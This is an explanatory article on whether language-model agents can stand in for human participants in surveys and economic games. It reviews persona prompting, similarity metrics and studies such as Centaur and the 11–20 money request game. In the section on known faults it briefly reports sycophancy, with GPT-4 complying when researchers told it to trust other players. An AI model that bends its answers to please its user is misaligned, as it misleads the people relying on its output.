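# Do language-model agents behave like people in social tasks, and what makes some tasks harder for them?

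## What is compared when a language model is called human-like

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Social scientists, economists and market researchers have begun to use such models in place of human research subjects. They describe a person to the model, give it a survey question or a game, and record the output as though a participant had answered. A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer or act as a person would in a survey, game or conversation. Simulated participants cost little, respond within seconds and do not tire of long questionnaires. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the goal as data that a researcher could use as if human subjects had supplied it. This description does not specify which property of the human data the simulated data must match, and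 studies differ on this more than their conclusions suggest.

### From text predictor to simulated participant

Developers first train a model to predict how documents continue, using a huge collection of books, news articles, code and web conversations. The result is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, illustrate the task in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) with a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. A plausible continuation has to fit David's ambition and Linda's ignorance of it. Marks and his co-authors infer that training for prediction equips a model to imitate a very wide range of characters, real and fictional. If they are right, such a model might also imitate a survey respondent.

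A base model only continues text, which makes it awkward to use, so developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". This post-training makes helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. It includes instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses) and learning from human feedback. The chatbots that the public uses have all gone through it. When someone asks such a chatbot to play a retired farmer, the model is in effect playing an assistant who is playing a retired farmer. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Emulate or Estimate?* that this double role-play may explain why post-trained models give such uniform answers. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that post-training narrows a model's output directly, with no assistant character involved.

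Researchers' main tool is the persona prompt, which gives the model a character, a set of demographic traits or a style to adopt. It can be as short as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from Anthis and colleagues. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used descriptions of about sixty words, built from the records of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. One describes a 68-year-old Australian man who is Roman Catholic, respects authority, trusts other people and takes a moderate part in community life. Base models have no slot for instructions, so Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the start of an interview, with the demographic facts in an earlier exchange, and let the model continue it.

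A single reply from a language model cannot represent a population, so researchers collect many. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program then draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Some researchers repeat one prompt many times. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, had two versions of ChatGPT play a set of economic games 30 times each, in separate sessions. Others use many personas and run each one once. For a survey on household spending, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, wrote 1,000 personas from the records of real American households.

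These designs measure different kinds of variety. Mei and colleagues point out that their human data vary between people, while their chatbot data vary within one chatbot, and a single person asked thirty times might be just as consistent. Using personas that mirror a real population meets that objection, but it does not guarantee that the answers will vary as much as people's do. Ziaei compared the standard deviation of simulated answers with that of real respondents' answers. For the most accurate model in the comparison, it was half the human figure. Raising that model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers and barely changed the spread. Much of the variety had already been lost in post-training. In this model's family, the base model's spread was 1.22 times the human figure, and the first stage of post-training cut the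 ratio to 0.59.

Researchers can also ask the model directly what share of a population would choose each answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this estimation, and they call adding up individual simulated answers emulation. A model may estimate the shares accurately but fail to reproduce them when it answers as one person after another.

### Four yardsticks

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers check simulated participants against real ones, and finds little consensus on what would show the simulated ones to be valid. Most checks test one of four things: whether a judge can tell the model from a person, whether averages or the direction of an effect match, whether the whole response distribution matches (the share of people, or of model runs, that choose each available answer), or whether the model predicts what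 a given individual will answer. Others look for agreement with economic theory or brain scans. Many researchers combine several of these checks, often without saying what each can establish.

A simple experiment, the dictator game, makes the differences easy to see. One player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. The game ends after that decision.

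Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of people give nothing and 60% give 50 out of 100. The mean gift is 30, although nobody gives 30. Suppose also that a model gives 30 on every run.

This model matches averages perfectly. Averages matter because most social science experiments report the effect of a treatment as a difference between two averages, and a simulation that reproduced such effects would be useful even if it got much else wrong. But a simulation can match an effect for the wrong reasons. Saxena and colleagues repeated a field experiment in which applicants for call-centre work chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one, at varying wages. As the wage gap widened, the human applicants moved gradually from one job to the other. The language models moved in the same direction but tended to switch all at once.

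A further difficulty is that when human effects are small, a model can match them without responding to the treatments. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, examined this problem in an archive of 70 American survey experiments. They counted a prediction as a pass when its difference from the human effect was, with statistical confidence, within a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed on 58 of 156 comparisons. A forecaster who predicted no effect every time would have passed on 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58, because so many of the human effects were close to zero. On the other 16, GPT-4 passed where the forecast of no effect failed, and a model that did not respond to the treatments would have had fewer than two such passes. Those 16 are the evidence of a real likeness, which the overall pass rate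 does not show. Shao and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose effects on stated intentions matched the human ones on three of four targets. A forecast of no effect would have passed on all four. When the same model received information about what most people think, its beliefs about public opinion shifted by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for the human participants.

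To compare whole distributions, a study needs a measure of distance. A common one is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two response distributions:

TVD = ½ Σ |p − q|

Here p is the share of people who choose an answer, q is the share of model runs that produce it, and the sum runs over all the answers. A value of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap. For the model that always gives 30, the differences are 0.4 for giving nothing, 0.6 for giving half and 1 for giving 30. They add up to 2, and half of that is 1, the worst possible score. But always giving 30 also matches the human mean exactly, so the same behaviour would pass in a study that reports average gifts and fail in one that reports distributions.

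Total variation distance ignores how far apart two answers are, so a gift of 49 counts as no closer to 50 than a gift of 0 does. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring how far, on average, answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared simulated answers to 59 questions about the economy with those of a real American panel. Answers sampled from the base version of Olmo 3 32B, an openly released model, had an average total variation distance of 0.274 from people's, no better than the 0.271 that comes from spreading answers evenly over the four options. On the Wasserstein distance, the same model did clearly better than the even spread (0.443 against 0.582), because its misses were mostly near the right answers. The post-trained version did worse on both measures when it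 answered as individuals (0.427 on total variation distance), but came closer than the base model when asked to estimate directly what share of people chose each option (0.185 against 0.223).

Entropy measures how divided the answers to a question are. It is low when nearly everyone agrees and high when answers are spread out. The usual formula multiplies the share of each answer by the logarithm of one over that share, then adds the results. With logarithms to base 2, the invented population has an entropy of 0.97, just under the maximum of 1 for two answers, while the model that always gives 30 has an entropy of 0. Entropy does not depend on which answers people choose, so a model that gave 10 in 40% of runs and 90 in the rest would match the human entropy exactly and still have a total variation distance of 1. The main use of entropy is to sort questions by how much people disagree on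 them. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark that also turns total variation distance into a score.

Predicting individuals is a stricter test than matching a population in one respect, because the model must match each answer to the right person. This matters most for a digital twin, a simulated participant built from one real person's interviews, survey answers or messages. People do not always repeat their own answers when asked again two weeks later, so some studies divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The test is less strict in another respect, because a model can score well by always giving the most common answer. In the invented game, where 60% of people give 50 and 40% give nothing, a model that always gives 50 predicts 60% of people correctly. A model that gives nothing in 40% of runs and 50 in the rest reproduces the population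 perfectly, but if it has no information about which people give nothing, it is right only 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²).

The same thing happens with real data. On 10,000 answers from twelve countries, Ziaei found that always guessing each question's most common answer was right 52.6% of the time. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was right 52.8% of the time when given a persona for each respondent. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee sound averages. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was still off by roughly 30% because the errors were not random.

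The last part of the comparison is the judge. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes recent models that pass in chats of five or fifteen minutes. A gift of money involves no conversation, so Mei and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule. They drew one choice from the chatbot and one from the human data, and counted whichever was more common among people as the more human. Under this rule, a model that always gives 50 beats the 40% of the invented population who give nothing and ties with everyone else, while a person drawn at random from that population wins against another only 24% of the time.

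| Model's gifts | Mean gift (people: 30) | Total variation distance | Individuals predicted | Wins and losses under the typicality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 | 30 | 1 | 0% | 0% and 100% |
| Always 50 | 50 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% and 0% |
| 0 in 40% of runs, 50 in 60% | 30 | 0 | 52% | 24% and 24% |

The middle row resembles a real result. In the dictator game, GPT-4 split the money equally in all 30 sessions, while people's gifts varied widely, and Mei and colleagues judged that it passed their test overall. They concede in a footnote that an interrogator who also knew how the chatbot plays would reach the opposite verdict, since identical answers every time would identify the machine. Saxena and colleagues later ran eight language models through five of the same games. Several scored above the human benchmark on the typicality rule by staying close to the most common human answer,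 and they missed the rest of the human range.

Which of these failures matters depends on how the model is used. A charity could use the model in the top row to forecast total donations, but an economist could not use it to simulate a market, because market outcomes often depend on how much people differ.

Researchers interpret the results in three ways. Anthis and colleagues argue that simulated participants are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and that their remaining faults can be fixed. Sceptics suspect that the likeness to people is shallow, that it comes partly from published studies in the models' training data, and that it does not carry over to new situations. Hullman and colleagues supply much of the argument for this view. The third view, supported by Hu and colleagues' results, is that the likeness depends on the task, so the same model can come close to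 people on opinion surveys but fall well short on moral dilemmas or risky choices.

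## The case that model agents can stand in for people

The argument for simulated participants starts with the models' training text. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) call language models "implicit computational models of humans" for two reasons. The training text contains a great deal of social information, from ordinary people discussing how to bargain or negotiate a job offer to most of the published research in social science, and developers design the models to respond to a prompt much as a person would. Horton and his colleagues call these simulated people *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory.

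The comparison with economic theory also limits the claim. Economists know that *Homo economicus* is a poor likeness of real people, but they use it to work out what follows from certain assumptions. Horton and colleagues want to use language models in the same way. A researcher gives a simulated person some money, information and preferences, observes the resulting choices, and tests anything interesting on real people. In the February 2026 version of the paper, they still write that the results need confirmation from human data. Language models are more flexible than mathematical models because they can respond to any situation that can be described in words.

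The first example from Horton and colleagues uses a survey question from 1986. Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a shop that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and about 82% called the rise unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question, giving it personas ranging from socialist to libertarian, and added rises to $16, $40 and $100. The left-leaning personas always condemned the original rise, the right-leaning ones were more tolerant, and larger rises generally drew more disapproval. The pattern held when they translated the question into ten languages or replaced the shovels with other goods. GPT-4's answers matched the direction of people's judgments well, but they are weaker evidence of how many people would object. For about half the combinations of persona and price, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times. The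 overall percentage therefore depends heavily on which political views the researcher gives the personas, and Kahneman and colleagues reported little about who their participants were.

Horton and colleagues try to improve a poor match between models and people. In simple dictator games, they told some simulated players to care only about equity, others only about the total payout and others only about themselves, and the players chose accordingly. Without such instructions, some models maximised the total and others tended to be selfish. The researchers then used these results to build samples of players whose choices came closer to people's in more complicated, two-stage games. All three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the software for these simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.

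### Predicting the results of experiments

A model that could predict which treatments work would be useful to social scientists even if its simulated participants did not resemble specific people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others do not, and all answer the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a participant, the message and the question, and asked how that person would respond. They averaged the simulated answers in each condition and used the difference between conditions as the predicted effect.

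GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. Measurement error in the experiments would keep even a perfect forecaster below 1, and correcting for it raises the correlation to 0.91. Anthis and colleagues mistakenly report this as "91% of the variation" in treatment effects, but the share of variation is the square of the correlation, about 83% (or 72% without the correction). They also list a score of −9% for an early version of GPT-3, which could be a correlation of −0.09 but not a share of variation, because a square can't be negative. With the same correction, members of the public scored 0.84 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.82. Experts, whose forecasts were available for only some of the studies, did about as well as GPT-4.

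Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be far off. Suppose that three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and that a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, although every prediction is double the real effect. GPT-4 made roughly this error in the study, a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, noted that GPT-4 put the effects at around twice their real size. This may help explain why GPT-4 did worse than a forecast of no effect in Shao and colleagues' analysis, which counted only predictions close to the measured effect.

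How much the error matters depends on the use. A health agency choosing which of ten vaccination messages to test needs only their ranking. Horton and colleagues also suggest using simulations for power calculations, which estimate how many participants an experiment needs. The error matters there because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit only a quarter of the people needed. Halving GPT-4's predictions would correct this if the factor of two also holds for new experiments.

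According to Bickley, combined model and human forecasts were more accurate than either alone, so GPT-4's errors must have differed at least partly from people's. It remains unclear how much GPT-4 can predict that people can't. Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt and colleagues did not report GPT-4's accuracy on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation could contribute most to science.

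### A model trained on human choices

Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 as OpenAI supplied it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained a model further on records of what people did in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains plain-text transcripts of 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released model from Meta, to predict the choices but not the surrounding instructions. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor. They describe the resulting model, Centaur, as able to predict and simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

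To test Centaur, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment and calculated the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to these people's actual choices. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, untuned Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur gave a typical human choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

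In this test Centaur was given the person's earlier choices in the session, which make the next choice easier to predict. A stand-in for a human participant has to produce the whole session alone. Binz and colleagues tried this in three experiments, feeding Centaur's own choices back into it. In a gambling task with two options, Centaur averaged 54.1 points (standard deviation 2.89) and people averaged 52.8 (standard deviation 2.90). In another task, where people differ in how far they plan ahead, Centaur's runs showed the same mixture of strategies as people's. These results are encouraging because studies usually find that simulated participants vary too little. They suggest that training on individual human choices can restore some of the variety that post-training removes.

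The claim that Centaur covers any experiment depends on how well it does outside its training data. Binz and colleagues first changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. Centaur gave the human choice a typical probability of 60%, against 53% for Llama. They then moved from two-option gambling tasks to one with three options, where Centaur reached 66% and Llama 54%. A specialised model reached 38%, but it was a weak comparison because its settings came from a two-option task. The test furthest from the training data used logic questions based on the American law school entrance exam, a subject the researchers had deliberately excluded from training. Centaur still did better than Llama, but its typical probability for people's answers was only 19%, against Llama's 15%.

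Centaur also came out ahead in six further tests, including economic games and moral decisions. The model therefore carries over to some new tasks, but a handful of tests cannot establish that it works for every experiment. Psych-101 consists largely of experiments on learning and decision-making, with a strong bias towards Western, educated participants, and Binz and colleagues have yet to add social psychology or economic games to it. They also say the data neglect individual differences, such as age and personality. This is a serious gap for survey researchers, who usually want to know how a particular kind of person would answer.

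Some of the debate about Centaur is over whether a model that predicts behaviour also explains it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well, but objects on theoretical grounds to treating this as evidence that it works like a human mind. A researcher who only wants predictions can ignore this question for tasks close to the training data. For tasks less like the training data, a similarity between how the model and the mind work would be one of the few reasons to expect the predictions to hold.

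### A Turing test for choices

Mei and colleagues tested whether a chatbot makes humanlike choices without any special training. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six economic games, some with two roles, and compared their choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played on a teaching platform. For each role, they compared a chatbot's choice with a randomly drawn human choice 10,000 times. The chatbot won if its choice was the more common of the two among people, lost if it was less common, and tied if both were equally common.

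As a benchmark, Mei and colleagues also matched random people against each other. Over all eight roles, GPT-4 won 45.2% of its comparisons and lost 31.3%, while a random person won 39.5% and lost the same share. They concluded that GPT-4 passed. GPT-3.5 failed, winning 30.0% and losing 45.3%.

| Role | What the player decides | GPT-4 wins | GPT-4 ties | GPT-4 loses | Random person wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
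| Ultimatum game, proposer | How much to offer, when a refusal leaves both players with nothing | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 39.6% |
| Bomb risk game | How many of 100 boxes to open for money, when one contains a bomb that destroys the winnings | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 43.7% |
| Public goods game | How much to pay into a pot, when each of four players receives half the total | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 42.9% |
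| Trust game, banker | How much of a tripled investment to return | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 41.3% |
| Dictator game | How much to give away | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| Ultimatum game, responder | The smallest offer to accept | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 41.3% |
| Trust game, investor | How much to entrust to the banker | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 42.4% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate or to defect for a higher payoff | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 24.8% |

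GPT-4 did better than a random person in five roles and slightly worse as the responder in the ultimatum game. Its clear failures were the prisoner's dilemma and the investor's role in the trust game, where it usually invested about half while people tended towards the extremes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 92% of first rounds, and people did so in 45%. Because people defect more often than they cooperate, GPT-4 lost the comparison whenever it cooperated and the person defected, which is 50.3% of the time (0.917 × 0.549).

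Data from the proposer's role show how the rule favors a model that never varies. GPT-4 offered exactly half in every session, which is also the most common human offer, so it tied with the roughly 34% of people who made that offer and beat everyone else. A model that reproduced the range of human offers would have won only 39.6% of its comparisons, the same share as a randomly chosen person.

GPT-4 split the money evenly in every session of the dictator game, but only about 21% of people did. It lost a third of its comparisons with people in that game because about 34% of them made a more common choice, probably giving nothing. Mei and colleagues report that a significant portion of people chose the most selfish option in the dictator game, in the public goods game and as the banker, and that the chatbots never did. They found that the best single description of the chatbots' behaviour was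 a player who weighs its own payoff and its partner's equally. A simulated population of such players would poorly predict any situation where the outcome depends on a selfish minority, such as whether people keep paying into a common fund.

Mei and colleagues' results on context support simulation better. When they asked the chatbots to explain their choices, or told them that a third party would observe, the chatbots became more generous, as people do, according to Stanford's *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better*. Jackson, one of the researchers, warned in the same article that nobody yet knew how stable these behaviours were or how the chatbots would act in other situations. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to models from other developers. A GPT model passed in every game, DeepSeek and Qwen failed one each,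 and Llama failed two. It concludes that more advanced models behave more like people. That may be true, but given how the test works, the advanced models may also just be better at finding the most common human choice.

### Known faults and proposed repairs

Anthis and colleagues concede that current simulations have five faults, and they argue that researchers can deal with all of them.

They call the first a lack of diversity, and attribute it to training for prediction and to the preferences of the users whose ratings shape post-training. Their example is a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent's number. Language models almost always pick 19 or 20, while people's choices are spread widely around a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues recommend richer prompts, such as the interview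 transcripts that Park and colleagues used. Another proposal is to use steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activations, for example towards more conservative views. Researchers can also ask the model directly for the distribution of answers. The evidence for these methods is uneven. Some studies of steering vectors found little benefit and harmful side effects, and one team found that the distributions models gave when asked directly were "wildly inaccurate".

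Anthis and colleagues use "bias" to mean systematic error about a social group, which is not quite its usual sense. About 90% of the chief executives of the largest American companies are men. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might simulate equal numbers of men and women, which would make it less biased in the ordinary sense but also less accurate. Naming a person's race or gender in the prompt can cause the opposite problem by pushing the model towards a stereotype of that group. Anthis and colleagues therefore suggest conveying this information indirectly, through names, places and the person's own writing.

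Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user. In trust games, GPT-4 trusted other players more than people do, and unlike people, it complied when researchers told it to trust the other players. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to forecast people's answers as an expert would, instead of playing the person, and cite Hewitt and colleagues' prompts as an example. Another option is to undo some of the post-training with further training or use a base model. But comparisons of base and post-trained models have given mixed results, and most developers of leading models no longer release base versions.

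Alienness means that a model reaches human-like results by a process unlike a person's. On personality questionnaires, for example, models reproduce the broad patterns but fail to match people's answers to individual questions, and the correlations between their traits are much larger than in people. Anthis and colleagues expect alienness to decrease as AI systems improve, and they cite Centaur, whose internal activity predicts human brain scans better than Llama's. But in one of the two brain-scan analyses, which used scans of people reading sentences, that advantage was only 0.007 in correlation and barely significant, so it is weak evidence that models in general are becoming more like people in how they work.

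The remaining fault is poor generalization, meaning a loss of accuracy on populations and questions unlike those researchers have already studied. Anthis and colleagues propose that researchers publish a model's predictions, along with forecasts from human experts, before collecting the human data. As of 2025, they had not seen anyone do this.

Researchers can already try several of these remedies against uniform, biased or sycophantic answers. For alienness and generalization, the proposals are mainly better theories and better tests, and Anthis and colleagues expect that the largest improvements may come from general progress in AI. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. In July 2025, Anthis told Stanford (2025) that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements if other researchers joined in. More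 than a year later, progress seems patchy. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded only weakly to information about public opinion.

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) take a more cautious view. They consider replacing human subjects unreliable, and study ways of adding model predictions to human data. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 randomly chosen people answer a question and 50% say yes. A model predicts 60% for those same people, and 62% for 10,000 others from the same population. The researcher subtracts the ten-point error found among the 500 from the 62% to get an estimate of 52%. If the model is good at predicting which individuals say yes, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 500 answers alone. If it is not, the researcher gains little, but the human answers still correct the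 model's average error. Because the method requires some human answers, it can't help with experiments that nobody could run on people, such as a change in national policy. Anthis and colleagues hope that simulations will eventually make such experiments possible.

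## The case that the likeness rests on memory and does not carry over

Researchers often test simulated participants on famous experiments, which journals, textbooks and websites had described many times before the models were trained. A model may match people on such a task because its training text contained the results. Sceptics also doubt that a match on one task is good evidence of a match on the next, since a model can do well on one task and fail on another that people would find almost the same. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) supports both objections with evidence from a little-known game.

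### A game that the models could not recite

They chose the 11–20 money request game because it is newer and less famous than the classic economic games, so a model is less likely to have memorised it. Its rules also fit into a few sentences, and a failure on such a simple game would cast doubt on simulations of more complicated situations.

This is the game from Anthis and colleagues' example of uniform answers. Each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 shekels and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012 to study level-k reasoning, a model of strategic thinking in which a player's level is the number of steps they take in reasoning about what the other player will do. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and asks for 20, the largest sure payment. A level-1 player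 expects the opponent to ask for 20, so asks for 19, which pays 39 if the guess is right. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9.

Game theory predicts that players will vary their requests, because an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. In equilibrium, every request that players use must pay the same average amount, 20 shekels. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the opponent asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. The same calculation gives the other shares in the table below. The human figures come from Arad and Rubinstein's students, as reported in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025).

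| Request | Level | Equilibrium, basic game | People, basic game | People, cycle version | People, costless version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% | 3% | 8% |

In the basic game, most of the 108 students asked for 17 or 18. The most common request, 17, was also the most profitable against this group. It would have earned 23 shekels on average (17 plus a 30% chance of 20 more), while a request for 19 would have earned 20.2.

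Between February and April 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, and four Llama models from Meta. The advanced models other than GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 spread its requests over all the levels, more widely than people do. Every model's distribution differed from the human one by more than chance could explain, and larger models were not consistently closer to it. Manning and Horton later found that GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs.

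The two other versions in the table test whether a model responds to a change in the rules. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the opponent asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17 plus any bonus, so going lower costs nothing extra. The students moved towards 19 in both versions, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. In the published figures, requests for 19 rise from 12% to 40% in the costless version, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' statement that people's choices did not change significantly there.

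A model that ignores the rules can seem to behave more like people when the game changes. One that always asks for 19 has a total variation distance of 0.88 from people in the basic game, but only about 0.60 in the costless version and 0.53 in the cycle version. A researcher who tested only the cycle version would have thought the model much more like people than one who tested only the basic game.

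### What prompting and fine-tuning changed

Gao and colleagues tried to improve the models' reasoning with several popular prompts. They asked the models to think step by step or take a deep breath, and told them that the task was important for someone's career. The largest models hardly reacted. Some smaller ones did, but Llama 2 7B, for instance, moved towards very low numbers that people rarely choose. GPT-4's choices implied shallower reasoning when the prompt was in Chinese than when it was in English, although the rules were the same. Personas based on 143 Americans who had played the game made the models' answers neither more varied nor more human.

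Examples had a stronger effect, mainly because the models copied them. Models shown sample answers of 18, 19 and 20 mostly chose numbers near those, and models shown 11, 12 and 13 chose low numbers. Access to Arad and Rubinstein's article brought GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers closer to people's, but a clear difference remained.

Only fine-tuning (further training on examples) produced a distribution of choices that was not statistically distinguishable from the human one. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 108 choices in the same proportions as the students', with reasons reconstructed from the article. The test therefore measured how well GPT-4o reproduced its training data. Manning and Horton show that such a fit can fail to carry over to other versions of a game. They instructed each of ten simulated players to always pick one particular number, and mixed the players in the same proportions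 as the human choices. The mixture matched the human choices in the basic game perfectly, but it predicted people's choices in the other two versions worse than GPT-4o did with no instructions.

Centaur, the model that Binz and colleagues trained on 160 psychology experiments, gave varied answers in the 11–20 game, but they did not match the human pattern. This is evidence against their claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment that can be described in words. The failure is less surprising because its training data does not yet include economic games.

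### Evidence of recall, and newer models

To check what the models remembered, Gao and colleagues asked each one 100 times to write out the instructions for two games. In the classic beauty contest game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The models reproduced these instructions correctly in 75% to 100% of attempts. For the 11–20 game, only Claude 3 Sonnet succeeded, in 2.9% of attempts. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. The models did badly in the 11–20 game, which tests the same kind of reasoning but whose instructions they could almost never reproduce.

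That pattern is suggestive, but two games are a small sample, and a model that can recite the rules has not necessarily memorised how people play. A more direct test is to keep the game and change a number. Kader and Lee (2024) did this with the beauty contest in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. In the usual version, where the target is two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4's choices implied an average of 2.39 steps of reasoning. When the target was half the average guess, the figure dropped to 0.56. The estimate fell for all six models tested but rose for people, from 0 to 1.08, though with wide margins of error. With a target of four-thirds, GPT-4's figure was 0. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly read about versions in which the right answer is a low number. People also did poorly with the four-thirds target, so the change from two-thirds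 to one-half is better evidence of recall.

Kader and Lee also reran the 11–20 game, including three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Gemini Flash Thinking 2.0 reasoned about as deeply as people or more so. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, like the older models, showed little reasoning beyond level 1. Misunderstanding can't explain this result, because every model answered questions about the rules correctly and could name the best reply to a known choice. But misunderstanding may explain some of the earlier failures. When Gao and colleagues asked their models for reasons, both Claude 3 models sometimes stated the bonus rule backwards, and GPT-3.5 called 12, 15 or 16 the highest request that guaranteed a profit.

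Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, come closest to a rerun on 2026 models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 on new games, including a version of the 11–20 game with requests from 50 to 70 and the largest bonus for undercutting by two. The models generally chose the right reply when the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, even at ten levels, but their accuracy fell sharply when they saw only 30 of the opponent's past choices. Most errors came from misjudging how many steps the opponent reasoned, and few from working out the wrong reply.

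These results weaken the idea that models ask for 19 because they cannot reason further. A model that assumes its opponent will ask for 20 should ask for 19, so its mistake is in what it assumes about people. But Zhang and Sarkar did not compare the models' choices with human ones, so it is still unclear whether a 2026 model would play the original game as people do. They also cite two studies from 2026 that support the memory argument. In one, models did much worse when random payoffs replaced those of well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the textbook strategy after a change in the payoffs made it wrong.

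### Effects where people showed none

A single game might be unrepresentative. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, meaning that the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as in the original study. They reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. In an article on the study's publication in *Nature Computational Science*, Tsinghua University describes this as "a high level of consistency".

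However, when the original study had found no significant effect, the models found one in 68% to 83% of cases. This makes the success rate much less impressive, because a method that reports an effect nearly every time will also report nearly all the real ones. Suppose a researcher has 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, and the simulation finds an effect for 80% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones. It will confirm eight true hypotheses and about 68 false ones. A confirmed hypothesis then has roughly a one in ten chance of being true, about the same as before the simulation. An ordinary experiment that finds an effect for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones would confirm eight true hypotheses and four or five false ones.

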